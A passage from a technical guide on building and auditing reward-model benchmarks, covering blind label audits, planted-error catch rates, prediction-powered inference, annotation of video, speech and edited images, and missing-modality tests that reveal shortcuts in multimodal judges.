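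Some teams hide only part of the machine's output. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) corrected a benchmark for identifying which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. Three lexicographers worked independently and saw neither the existing label nor any model's choice. But to make long lists easier to use, the screen highlighted senses that the earlier annotation or the models had considered plausible. The team explained in the instructions that a highlight was not a hint, but acknowledges that the highlights may still have influenced the choices. Listing the senses in random order without highlights would have taken longer but avoided this doubt.

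In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first checked a model's emotion labels on 40 passages with the labels visible, and agreed with the model 70% to 80% of the time. The team then tried hiding the labels, but went back to showing them for the next 160 passages. When annotators can see the labels, their agreement reflects both the model's accuracy and its influence on them, so it can't show how good the model is.

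### Planting known errors

When reviewers have to see the machine's label, builders can measure how often reviewers accept a wrong one. The builders take pairs for which experts have already determined the correct label, reverse some of the labels, and mix these pairs into the normal work. The share of reversed labels that reviewers correct is their catch rate. The builders must restore the correct labels before they release the benchmark.

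Suppose reviewers correct 45 of 50 planted errors. Their catch rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 96%. If they also change 5% of the ordinary labels, and those changes are right, then about 0.2% to 1.3% of the ordinary labels are still wrong.

This estimate is too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Reversing the label on a random pair usually produces an obvious mistake, while a panel's real errors tend to be on difficult pairs. A better source of planted errors is a pilot in which people label pairs without help and experts settle any disagreements between those people and the panel. The panel's confirmed mistakes can then be used as the planted errors. Builders should also include some difficult pairs with correct labels, because reviewers who know that errors have been planted may start changing correct labels.

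### Auditing a random sample

A blind audit measures the errors that remain after this checking. New annotators relabel a random sample of the finished benchmark without seeing its labels.

When an auditor disagrees with a benchmark label, either one may be wrong. If 2% of the benchmark's labels are wrong and the auditors independently make mistakes on 5% of pairs, they will disagree with the benchmark on 6.8% of pairs. A third person, ideally an expert, should therefore settle each disagreement without knowing which label came from the benchmark. Only disagreements where the benchmark was wrong count towards its label error rate.

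If the audit finds 4 wrong labels in 100, the estimated error rate is 4%, but another sample of 100 could easily contain two or seven. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of wrong labels in the sample, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.04 and n = 100, the range is 1.6% to 9.8%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.2% to 7.8%. It works poorly when errors are rare, and here its upper limit is too low.

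An audit that finds no errors in a sample of labels only sets an upper limit on the error rate. At 95% confidence, that limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so a clean sample of 300 can't rule out an error rate of about 1%. If 1% of all labels were wrong, a sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049.

| Pairs audited | 95% interval if 4% are wrong | Upper limit if none are wrong |
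|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1% to 13.5% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 1.6% to 9.8% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 2.3% to 6.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.0% to 5.4% | 0.3% |

Most teams have time to audit 300 pairs. At the 65 seconds per pair that Li and colleagues estimated for VL-RewardBench, one person would need about five and a half hours, though pairs with long clips would take longer.

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of this kind. The benchmark tests reward models that judge individual steps of reasoning, and most of its 6,216 items are correct solutions into which GPT-4o inserted errors. Five volunteers checked 10% of the items and found that over 92% of the changes were correct and reasonable. If the sample was random, a failure rate of 8% in about 620 items has a confidence interval of roughly 6% to 10%, or around 400 to 650 faulty items across the whole benchmark. Song and colleagues take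 the result as confirmation of the benchmark's quality, but an error rate of 8% is large enough to matter when two reward models have similar scores.

### Sampling each category

The overall error rate can be low even when one category has many wrong labels. If 22% of labels are wrong in a category that makes up a tenth of a benchmark, and 2% are wrong in the rest, the overall rate is 4%. A random sample of 100 pairs would include about ten from that category, and roughly a third of the time it would contain at most one of the category's errors.

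Builders should sample each important category separately. In a benchmark of generated media, the obvious categories are images, video and audio. But every HKUST prompt has both sound and a picture, so separating speech, music and other sounds, or still images and video, would be more useful there. Builders should also take a separate sample of pairs in which a response relied on a machine-written caption.

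Equal samples from categories of different sizes need weighting. Suppose that auditors check 75 pairs from each of the four HKUST sources, with these invented results:

| Source | Pairs in benchmark | Wrong in 75 | Error rate | Estimated wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVHBench | 557 | 1 | 1.3% | 7 |
| AV-Odyssey | 417 | 3 | 4.0% | 17 |
| OmniBench | 281 | 2 | 2.7% | 7 |
| WorldSense | 120 | 9 | 12.0% | 14 |

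The auditors found 15 errors in 300 pairs, or 5%, but this overstates the benchmark's error rate because WorldSense pairs, which have a higher error rate, make up a quarter of the sample but only 9% of the benchmark. Weighting each source's error rate by its number of pairs in the benchmark gives about 46 wrong pairs out of 1,375, or 3.3%. The separate rates also show that the builders should recheck the WorldSense pairs first. A simple random sample of 300 would have included only about 26 WorldSense pairs.

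### Errors on which the models agree

To save money, benchmark builders often send human reviewers only the pairs that models disagree on. This finds many errors per hour of work, but it misses errors that all the models share. In Kohli's sentence task, about 29 of the panel's 319 unanimous verdicts were wrong, and reviewers who received only disputed items would not have seen any of them.

Philippov and colleagues had eight versions of GPT-5.5 answer all 4,917 items in the word-sense benchmark, and sent the 363 items where at least six versions disputed the existing label to three lexicographers. An item stayed only if at least two lexicographers agreed on a sense. The team changed 211 labels, confirmed 96 and removed 56 items. The other 4,554 items kept their old labels without review. On about 4,050 of those, no version of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the old label, so any errors there would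 have been missed even if a single dispute had been enough to trigger a review.

Philippov and colleagues don't give an error rate for the whole benchmark, because the reviewed items were not a random sample. They also point out that the corrections favour language models, since a label could change only if GPT-5.5 had disputed it. Where the old label and the models shared a mistake, the label stayed and the wrong answer still counts as correct. A blind audit of 300 of the 4,554 unreviewed items would show how common these mistakes are. The team also published every lexicographer's choices, so others can trace each change.

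Leung and colleagues had a person review the models' 870 unanimous decisions in their citation benchmark, and the reviewer confirmed all of them. If that review was reliable, the error rate among such decisions is probably below 0.4%, compared with 9.1% in Kohli's data. Unanimous decisions about citations may be easier to get right. But Leung and colleagues describe only one reviewer and don't mention hiding the models' verdicts, so anchoring could also explain the perfect record. Having someone else relabel 100 of the decisions without seeing those verdicts would help distinguish the two explanations, because an error rate near Kohli's would produce about nine errors.

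### Prediction-powered inference

When a machine-labelled set is too large for people to review, prediction-powered inference can use a small sample that people have labelled to correct a score based on the machine labels. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method assumes the machine labels are biased and measures the bias. Extra machine labels then make the estimate more precise without adding new bias.

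Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for a refined version called PPI++. Applied to a reward model's accuracy, it is:

estimate = H + λ(M − m)

H is the reward model's accuracy against human labels in the small sample, m is its accuracy against machine labels in the same sample, and M is its accuracy against machine labels on the remaining pairs. The weight λ determines how much the machine labels count. They have no effect when λ is 0, and setting λ to 1 gives the original form of the method.

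Suppose that a panel has labelled 10,000 pairs and that people have blindly relabelled a random 400 of them. The results for one reward model are:

- It matches the human label on 296 of the 400 pairs, so H is 74%.
- It matches the panel's label on 316 of the same pairs, so m is 79%.
- It matches the panel's label on 80% of the other 9,600 pairs, so M is 80%.

With λ = 1, the estimate is 74% + (80% − 79%) = 75%. In the sample, the panel's labels overstated the reward model's accuracy by five points, so the method subtracts five points from the 80%. This bias arises when a panel and a reward model share mistakes. If the panel mislabelled 40 of the 400 pairs, the reward model must have made the same mistake on 30 of them and picked the right response on the other 10.

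In that case, the margin of error is about 3.2 percentage points. The 400 human labels alone would give a margin of 4.3 points, and matching the combined estimate would take roughly 740 human labels. The 9,600 machine labels alone give a margin of 0.8 points, but their estimate of 80% is five points too high. The most precise combined estimate here uses a λ of about 0.75, which reduces the margin slightly, to 3.0 points. The less useful the machine labels are for predicting the human ones, the closer the best λ is to zero.

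Each reward model needs its own correction, because a panel can share more mistakes with one model than with another. Fiedler shows the problem with a shared correction, using a different method that estimates how often a judge accepts correct and incorrect answers. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, it accepted right answers from Qwen 2.5 about 38 percentage points more often than wrong ones. For Gemma 3, the difference was only 9 points. In the biology tests, a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models ranked the less accurate one higher, with high confidence.

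In a reward-model benchmark, the same human labels can be used to correct each model's score separately. The 400 labels record which of two fixed responses is better, so they apply to every reward model that runs on those pairs. In Fiedler's tests, each model needed its own human labels because it wrote its own answers.

The method corrects the average score but doesn't identify which pairs are mislabelled, so it can't repair the benchmark. It also treats the human labels as correct. If reviewers see the panel's labels and accept some of its mistakes, H moves towards m and the correction becomes too small. The sample must therefore be random, and reviewers must label it without seeing the panel's labels.

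### What the documentation should state

With the following information, readers can judge the labels for themselves:

- the number of pairs at each stage, with totals that match the released files
- the models, prompts and thresholds behind the machine labels
- the number of reviewers, their background and how many judged each pair
- what the reviewers could see, including machine labels, scores and answer keys
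- agreement between reviewers before any discussion or filtering
- the share of labels that reviewers confirmed, reversed or discarded, by category
- the number of planted errors and the share that reviewers caught
- the size of the blind audit, how the builders drew the sample, and the error rate with its interval, overall and by category
- the original and revised label for every pair, with each reviewer's vote

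## Labelling video, speech, sound and generated images

Annotators can skim a text answer, but they have to watch a video or listen to a recording from start to finish. The videos used for questions about video in Jin and colleagues' CASIA benchmark average 207 seconds, so playing one once takes more than three times as long as the 65 seconds Li and colleagues estimated for checking a pair in VL-RewardBench. Annotators can't listen to two recordings at once, so they compare the second with their memory of the first. Equipment matters too, because laptop speakers can hide a hum that is obvious through headphones.

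Annotators and reward models may also get different evidence. A person watches the whole video, while many models receive only a sample of its frames. A model given 16 frames from a five-minute video receives one about every 19 seconds and can miss the event that decides the label.

### Answers about video

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VideoRewardBench*, collected 1,563 pairs of text answers about 1,482 videos. They used different methods for different types of question:

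| Type of question | Pairs | Source of the responses | Who decided the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long descriptions | 283 | Three of five models | Majority of three people |
| Short questions about what happens | 413 | The answer key and a wrong option | The answer key alone |
| Knowledge | 238 | Ten attempts by one model | The answer key, then three people |
| Reasoning | 278 | Ten attempts by one model | The answer key, then three people |
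| Safety | 351 | Six models | An automatic safety score, then a majority of three people |

They first dropped prompts with videos longer than 10 minutes. They then had a strong model answer the short, knowledge and reasoning questions without the video, and removed the ones it got right. Qwen2-VL-7B tried the remaining questions with the video, and they removed the ones it got right too. Because the description and safety prompts are open-ended, they went through only the length filter, and a judge may be able to rank some of their 634 pairs without the video.

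As in VL-RewardBench, dropping the questions that models get right raises the share of wrong labels. If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, so the question stays. For knowledge and reasoning, three annotators checked the reasoning behind the answer marked correct, and one critical flaw was enough to discard the pair. This check would probably catch most wrong keys, since an argument for a wrong answer usually has a flaw. The 413 short pairs, 26% of the benchmark, had no human check, so a blind audit should start with them.

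For the long descriptions, annotators chose the better answer or a tie and recorded how strong their preference was. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues dropped ties and three-way splits. If a prompt still had several pairs, they removed the one with the strongest average preference and picked one of the others at random. Removing the strongest preference makes the benchmark harder, but it also makes the chosen pairs more likely to have a narrow majority. Of the 400 original prompts, 117 dropped out because of long videos, ties or disagreement, which left 283 pairs.

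The abstract lists GPT-4o as the best judge, at 57.0%, but the results list Gemini 2.5 Pro at 63.6%. Scores also depend on the number of frames. With more frames, judges trained to write critiques improved more than other types, while a model that writes a critique and then a number got slightly worse. Published scores should therefore include the number of frames the model received.

### Three ways to label generated video

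Annotators can choose between two generated videos, rate each one on a scale, or answer yes-or-no questions about it. *VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used a three-point scale for five qualities, such as visual quality and consistency over time. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used checklists with 61 questions for an image and 64 for a video. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) had five annotators label the same material both by comparing videos and by giving single videos a pass or fail.

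| Method | Source | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two videos | Lian and colleagues | 55% | 0.35 |
| Pass or fail | Lian and colleagues | 77% | 0.49 |
| Three-point scale, trial with 30 videos | He and colleagues | 63% to 73% | 0.27 to 0.49 |
| Three-point scale, trial with 100 videos | He and colleagues | 57% to 91% | −0.09 to 0.57 |
| Yes-or-no checklist | Xu and colleagues | 89% | Depends on the share of "yes" answers |

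Lian and colleagues argue that both older methods, comparing pairs and scoring on a scale, produce noisy labels. Annotators have to choose arbitrarily when two videos are about equally good, and neighbouring scores on a scale have no clear boundary between them. As evidence against scales, they cite a kappa below 0.1 in VideoScore's second trial, but kappa was that low for only two of the five qualities, visual quality (0.088) and factual consistency (−0.089). It was 0.125 for the match between prompt and video, and above 0.56 for both consistency over time and amount of motion. The VideoScore paper describes its values as around 0.4 or 0.5, which fits the first trial better than the second.

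The low kappa for visual quality may be due to the 100 videos being too similar in quality rather than to confusion among the raters, who gave the same score 79% of the time. If that is the average agreement between two raters, a kappa of 0.088 implies that chance agreement was about 77%, as it would be if nearly nine in ten ratings were the same score. Across the full dataset, He and colleagues found a balanced spread of scores for every quality except motion, so the trial was probably unusual. A pilot should include similar numbers of bad, average and good videos, because otherwise it can't show whether raters can tell them apart.

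In this dataset, twenty raters scored 1,000 to 2,000 videos each, and about 33,600 videos have human scores. Most videos were therefore scored by only one rater, with no second score to correct errors, so it matters a lot that the raters agree with one another.

The 89% for VisionReward's checklists is raw agreement, so it isn't comparable with VideoScore's kappa. If half of the answers were "yes", 89% would correspond to a kappa of 0.79, but if 90% were "yes", the kappa would be only 0.41. The answers were uneven enough that Xu and colleagues had to rebalance them before training their model. VideoScore's raters had slightly higher raw agreement on motion, at 91%.

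Checklists also raise raw agreement by splitting scales into steps. Suppose a five-point scale for sharpness becomes four yes-or-no questions, one for whether the video reaches each level from 2 to 5. Two raters who would have scored the video 3 and 4 disagree on the scale but give the same answer to three of the four questions.

The comparison by Lian and colleagues is better evidence because the same people used both methods, but part of the gap may come from the number of options annotators had. If the raw figures are the average agreement between two annotators, chance agreement on the comparisons was about 30%, which is possible only with at least four options. Kappa doesn't fully remove the effect of having more options.

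Lian and colleagues turn the verdicts into pairs by treating every pass as better than every fail. If annotators' errors are independent, 77% agreement means that each annotator is right about 87% of the time. If half of the videos deserve to pass and one person labels each video, fewer than 2% of the pairs would be the wrong way round. In about 23%, both videos would deserve the same verdict, and the preference would come from one annotator's mistake. Taking the majority of three verdicts on each video would reduce both problems.

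Lian and colleagues also pair videos made from different prompts. This provides plenty of training data, but benchmark pairs should share a prompt. Their 300,000 videos come from 20,000 prompts, or about 15 each, so many same-prompt pairs should have one pass and one fail. Pass-or-fail labels can't rank two videos that both pass, so builders still need direct comparisons for those.

### What is said and how it is said

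A voice assistant can give an upset user a sensible answer in a cheerful voice. A single label for the whole reply would not show whether the annotator objected to the words or the tone.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SpeechJudge*, labelled word errors and naturalness separately. They used six speech generators to make 99,000 pairs of recordings, each pair reading the same text. Annotators first marked whether each recording had added, missing or mispronounced words. They then compared the two recordings for naturalness on a five-point scale and were told to ignore minor errors in individual words. A professional firm in China supplied the 69 annotators, who worked for two months. Two annotators judged each pair, and a third joined if they disagreed, which happened about half the time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues put the market value of the work at about $70,000, or 28 cents per annotation.

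Two annotators agreed on naturalness 50.7% of the time when they could call a tie, and 69.0% when the researchers left ties out. If each recording wins half the time, 69% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.38, close to the 0.35 that Lian and colleagues found for pairs of videos.

The test set has 1,000 pairs, with no ties and full agreement among the annotators. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best general model, matched 69.1% of these labels. That figure is not comparable to the 69.0% agreement between annotators, which also includes pairs on which they disagreed. Some of the labels are probably still wrong. If errors are independent, 69.0% agreement implies that each annotator is right about 81% of the time, and that two who agree are right about 95% of the time.

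Zhang, Wang and colleagues made a second test with 500 pairs, each with an actor's recording of a sentence and a computer-generated clone of it. They labelled the actor's recording as more natural in every pair, without asking listeners. On this test, two programs for detecting fake speech got about 99% right and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 51%. Both detection programs had scored below 50% on the main test. The labels in the second test record which voice is human, and listeners might find some of the clones just as natural.

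In *AudioJudge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) use one model judge to assess the words, another to assess tone, rhythm and accent, and a third to assess clarity and fluency. A majority vote then combines the verdicts, so a reply with the wrong facts can win by two votes to one because it sounds better. A benchmark should therefore keep all three verdicts. To test the method, they collected 508 human judgements of 13 speech systems on 82 instructions. The model judges' ranking of the systems had a correlation of up to 0.91 with the human ranking. With only about six human judgements per instruction, the data are better suited to ranking systems than to labelling individual pairs.

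Manakul and colleagues also had two new listeners repeat six existing listening tests. The listeners' agreement with the labels ranged from 69.5%, on whether two pronunciations were the same, to 83%, on whether two clips had the same speaker. They correctly identified the faster clip 78% of the time. A program can label speaking rate by dividing the number of words by the duration, but builders still need listeners to label naturalness, which depends on how people hear the recording.

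Another approach is to decide the label before making the recording. For *WavReward*, Ji, Liang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write three replies to each user: one with suitable words and the right voice (scored 5), one with suitable words and the wrong voice (scored 3), and one with irrelevant words (scored 1). Speech generators produced the recordings. Programs then removed recordings with too many wrong words or the wrong emotion, and five experts checked and adjusted the text, speech and scores. The final set has 30,000 dialogues.

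With this method, the builders know what is supposed to be wrong with each reply. But the label may be wrong if the recording doesn't match the script. If a speech generator fails to produce the accent in the script, for example, a reply with a score of 5 may deserve a 3. Ji and colleagues suspect that their accent data are less accurate than the rest. The experts also started from the preset scores, so anchoring may have led them to accept some wrong ones.

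Automatic transcription can help check the words, but it works less well on expressive speech. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the error rate of automatic transcripts with their annotators' judgements of accuracy. For ordinary speech, the annotators found more mistakes as the error rate rose. For expressive speech, this link became much weaker once the error rate passed about 12%. Ji and colleagues removed sentences with an error rate above 5%, which probably also removed some expressive recordings that people would have understood.

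Models label tone less reliably than words. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) warns against assuming that a model can reason reliably about how somebody speaks just because it has access to a recording. In Manakul and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-Audio did no better than chance on pronunciation and speaking rate with a basic prompt. Joining the two clips into one recording raised its accuracy on pronunciation from 46% to 66%, but its accuracy on speaking rate reached only 54%.

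Published agreement rates for such judges also depend on how researchers count ties. In *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for generated conversations, an automatic judge agrees with individual annotators 65% to 73% of the time across six qualities. These rates include half a point whenever only one of the two picks a tie. If both chose at random among the three verdicts, agreement would be 56%, so 65% is a modest result.

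Separate questions also help with sound effects, which have no words to check. If the prompt is "a dog barks, then a door slams", annotators can first check whether both sounds occur in the right order and then judge how realistic they are.

### One image, several criteria

An edited image should follow the instruction, look good and leave the rest of the original unchanged. These aims can conflict, since a model that returned the original image would preserve it perfectly but not follow the instruction.

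Suppose that the instruction for a street photograph is to make a woman's coat red. Edit A turns the whole coat red but changes her face and a shop sign. Edit B changes nothing except the coat, but half of the coat stays grey. All the annotators agree on these scores:

| Criterion | Edit A | Edit B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | 1.0 | 0.5 | A is better |
| Preserves the rest | 0.4 | 1.0 | B is better |
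| Visual quality | 0.8 | 0.8 | Tie |

A and B have equal visual quality, so the overall verdict depends on the other two criteria. An annotator who gives the instruction 60% of the weight and preservation 40% scores A at 0.76 and B at 0.70. One who weights them equally scores A at 0.70 and B at 0.75. The two annotators agree about everything in the images but give opposite overall labels. A third annotator would break the tie, but that would only show which priority is more common among the three.

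If the benchmark stores only the overall label, a reward model that prefers B may be marked wrong even though B is better on preservation. With a label for each criterion, users can score the model on what matters to them. For a portrait-editing app, that might be whether the face stays the same. Jin and colleagues' benchmark ties each label to a stated criterion.

Models trained on overall labels can also learn hidden priorities from them. Xu and colleagues analysed 10,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a set of human preferences between generated images, and found that the preferred and rejected images differed more on some qualities than on others. After they trained an image generator on such preferences, its images also showed biases across several qualities.

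Their remedy is to train only on pairs in which one image is at least as good as the other on every dimension. A benchmark could use the same rule, and people with different priorities would accept its labels. But the rule discards pairs in which the criteria conflict, and those conflicts make edits hard to judge. If three criteria were independent and never tied, one image would win on all three in only 25% of pairs. With five criteria, the figure would be about 6%. Criteria are usually correlated to some extent, so the real loss would be smaller, but a separate label for each criterion would let builders keep all the pairs.

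Annotators need the original to judge preservation, so the screen should show it next to both edits and let them flip between the versions. A model judge can miss preservation failures even when it has the original. In *Modality Maturity Index*, Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026) examined a small sample of outputs that their judge had accepted and people had rejected. Most were responses to requests to edit or adapt an image or video, and they hadn't stayed faithful to the original, although the judge had received it. Builders who use models to label edits should therefore ask about preservation separately and have people check those verdicts.

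### Equipment, playback and language

Several practical controls can prevent mistakes that look like differences of opinion:

- **Headphones.** The listening test for *VoiceStar* (2025), a speech generator, told people to use a headset. Builders can check this with three tones, one of them slightly quieter than the others. A second tone has opposite phases in the left and right channels, so it partly cancels out over loudspeakers. People without headphones will often pick it as the quietest.
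- **Screens.** Annotators can read a line of small text and pick out a faint grey shape before they start. The software should also record the window size, since a small window hides flaws.
- **Full playback.** In the *VoiceStar* test, the answer buttons stayed locked until the clips had played to the end. This shows that the clip played, but the person may have left the room. An occasional question about the last few seconds would catch that.
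- **Irrelevant faults.** Some *VoiceStar* clips were random segments of longer recordings, so the instructions told listeners not to penalise a missing syllable at the start or end.

Loudness can affect a judgement even when the explanation doesn't mention it. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) examines how loudness, richer content and emotional delivery affect model judges of speech, and compares the judges with 15 human listeners on 60 pairs. One judge, UniSRM, produced explanations for the loudness pairs that all referred to prosody, naturalness or quality, and none contained the words "loud", "loudness" or "volume". Because written reasons can't show that loudness had no effect, builders should match the average loudness of the two clips before anyone labels them, unless the prompt is about volume. If the prompt asks for a whisper, for example, matching the clips would remove the evidence.

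The same caution applies to video formats. He et al. converted all their videos to 8 frames per second and cropped out one generator's watermark so that raters couldn't recognise the generator. Resolutions still ranged from 256 × 256 to 1024 × 576. Matching them would make sense if raters are judging whether the video follows the prompt, but not if they are also judging sharpness. Converting the frame rate can also change a video's quality, because adding frames can create blur and dropping them can hide flicker. Storing both the original and converted files lets a reviewer check for these changes.

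Annotators' language skills are harder to control. In SpeechJudge, two annotators agreed on 74.4% of ordinary Chinese pairs and 61.7% of English ones, excluding ties. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the annotators, most of whom were native Mandarin speakers, although those who judged English had passed a proficiency requirement. This is plausible, but agreement was almost the same when ties are included, at 55.5% for Chinese and 54.9% for English. The researchers also suggest that the English recordings may have been closer in quality and so harder to tell apart. Having native English speakers relabel a few hundred of the English pairs would help separate the two explanations. Agreement was lowest on sentences that mix the two languages, at 36.3% with ties, barely above the 33% expected if annotators chose at random among three verdicts.

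Recruitment sites don't always let builders select annotators by language. The *VoiceStar* team couldn't select native speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and had to use a proxy. A short listening test in the target language, such as finding the one mispronounced word in a sentence, would measure annotators' language skill directly.

### A grade for each modality

Some responses combine several modalities, such as a recipe with a video and a spoken introduction. Patel, Hupkes and Strader wrote separate criteria for each modality of the response to each of their 893 prompts. For a request to learn crochet, the criteria cover whether the video shows how to move the hook, whether there are images of the patterns, and whether the audio pronounces "crochet" correctly. A judge grades each criterion using only the output in that modality. Scores are averaged within each modality first, so a video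 with ten criteria doesn't count for more than a recording with two.

A single average can still hide the problem. A response that scores 0.9 for text, 0.9 for images and 0 for a missing video averages 0.6. So does one that scores 0.6 on all three, though its faults are quite different. A benchmark should therefore publish the separate scores.

To test the criteria, Patel and colleagues compared the model judge's verdicts with those of people who hadn't seen the criteria. The two agreed on 70.8% of 1,499 verdicts, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.41. Raw agreement was lowest for images, at 66.5%, and highest for video, at 74.4%. Some of the disagreement arose because people could see the whole response while the judge saw one modality at a time, so a low figure doesn't always mean that the judge made a mistake.

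Grading each modality separately can't reveal a mismatch between them. A video of a drummer and a recording of drums may each be excellent, but if the sound comes half a second late, the result is poor. Patel and colleagues didn't attempt to check how well modalities match. Builders can add this check by having annotators grade the picture with the sound off, then the sound without the picture, and finally only how well the two match when played together.

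## Testing the finished benchmark for shortcuts

In the HKUST pair about the man who catches a fish, the chosen response picks an option and gives reasons, while the rejected one says that nobody can tell from the video. The label is correct, but a judge could identify the chosen response without watching the video, because a response that gives an answer is usually preferred to one that doesn't.

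A feature like this is a shortcut because it points to the chosen response even if the judge never sees or hears the input. If a benchmark has many shortcuts, a judge can score well while ignoring the media. Builders can look for shortcuts using the pairs and labels they already have.

### Removing the sound and the pictures

The missing-modality test compares a judge's accuracy in four runs:

1. with everything
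2. without the sound
3. without the images or video
4. with neither, so that the judge gets only the question and the two responses

A test that hides images or sound should keep everything else the same. *ASTERISM* (2026), a benchmark of questions about several images, turns hidden images uniformly grey but keeps their number, order and size. Sound could similarly be replaced with silence of the same length. If a judge relies on captions, the test has to remove those too.

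If the prompt also has to change, builders should check how much the new wording matters. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), a study of thirteen vision-language judges, tests this with a control that keeps the image fixed and deletes only the paragraph telling the judge to ignore the image.

The clearest warning sign is a score well above 50% in the fourth run, because the judge receives no video or audio in that run. Small drops in the second and third runs are harder to interpret. For example, a video of a barking dog shows the dog and plays the bark, so a judge may need only the picture or only the sound.

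When the responses are images or recordings, builders can hide the prompt instead. If a judge still picks the preferred image, the pair tests general picture quality more than faithfulness to the prompt. For edited images, builders can hide the original to check whether the pair tests how well the edit preserves it.

### What the HKUST runs show

Chan and colleagues ran the first three versions of the test on five omni-modal judges. The figures are pairwise accuracy, averaged over both orders of the responses:

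| Judge | Everything | Without audio | Without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.8% | 80.7% | 78.6% |
| Qwen-Omni-7B | 74.0% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| MiniCPM-2.6-O | 71.0% | 69.9% | 67.2% |
| Qwen-Omni-3B | 70.7% | 69.4% | 60.5% |
| Baichuan-Omni | 69.9% | 67.3% | 66.8% |

The paper finds that no single modality is enough for these judges to reach peak performance, and concludes that the benchmark therefore needs all of them. But most of the pairs don't need every modality. If Gemini guesses at random on the pairs it can't decide, its scores imply that it can decide 68% of the pairs with all modalities, 61% without audio and 57% without images. On this estimate, audio makes the difference on only about 6% of pairs.

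Chan and colleagues don't report a run with both pictures and sound removed, so it isn't clear how Gemini decides the other pairs. If it scored 50% on text alone, the pairs would require pictures or sound, but the two would be largely interchangeable. Adding only pictures to the text would provide 91% of the gain from adding both, and adding only sound would provide 85%. If it scored 75% on text alone, text would be enough to decide about half of the pairs. Neither result would support the claim that the typical pair needs text, sound and pictures together.

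Some pairs may still need all three inputs. Even with all of them, Gemini can't pick a winner in about a third of the pairs, and these may include the ones that require careful listening and looking. Builders could check this by having people judge a sample with the sound off.

The results for judges that use captions are less consistent than the paper claims. Without audio captions, InternVL3-2B rose from 43.5% to 54.0%, and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny gained 0.3 points. In single-response judging, six of the 13 vision-language judges did better without captions. The captions may have confused them, or the extra text may have made the task harder to follow. The paper's running text also attributes Qwen-Omni-3B's vision-only result to Qwen-Omni-7B.

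### Judges that ignore the image or the sound

A small drop can also mean that the judge wasn't using the missing input in the first place. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested this with 26 judges and 1,804 samples. Each judge rated a response from 1 to 10, then rated it again after the researchers had changed the input. A judge that checks responses against the image should lower its rating when the image disappears. The measure is the average share of the possible drop:

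drop = (original rating − new rating) / (original rating − 1)

If a rating falls from 9 to 5, the drop is 4/8, or 0.5. A rating that rises counts as no drop.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Black image and no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
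| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

GPT-5.1 would lower a rating of 9 by about a point and a half when the image was replaced with a black one. It would take off only slightly more for an unrelated image, which can't be explained by the possibility that a judge might treat a black image as a technical fault and give the response the benefit of the doubt. Reasoning didn't reliably help. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's drop for black images from 0.54 to 0.68, but the drop was smaller for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B (0.18) than for the ordinary version (0.34). The developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

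Most judges get some information from the image. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) replaced the image with a blank one and measured how well judges could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They did worse than with the original image in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition.

Plausible reasoning can distract a judge from what the image shows. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared corrected responses with damaged ones. Judges did well when both the visual claims and the reasoning were wrong, but their accuracy fell substantially when only the visual claims were wrong and the reasoning stayed plausible. Some judges had misread the image, while others answered a direct question about it correctly and still chose the wrong response. Asking that question is a simple way to distinguish errors in perception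 from errors in judgment.

Judges also neglect sound. In one HKUST pair, the question is whether the water in a clip is making a sound, and splashing is audible throughout. Qwen-Omni-7B preferred the response that said no, giving as its reason that the response discussed the video, and criticised the correct response for not mentioning the visuals. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which several audio models kept much of their score without the audio, and followed the words when words and tone conflicted.

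*ParaS2S* (2025) describes the same fault in general audio models acting as judges, which infer a speaker's tone from the words spoken. It addresses this by training the parts of the judge that analyze speech on recordings of the same words in different styles. Benchmark builders can similarly pair two responses that have identical words, only one of which has the right tone, so that the label can't be inferred from a transcript.

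Builders should run the missing-modality test with several judges, including some known to use the media. A judge that ignores images will score the same without them on any benchmark. It should still score about 50% on pairs that require seeing the image, so a high score with all media removed suggests the pairs are flawed.

### Finding pairs that the text gives away

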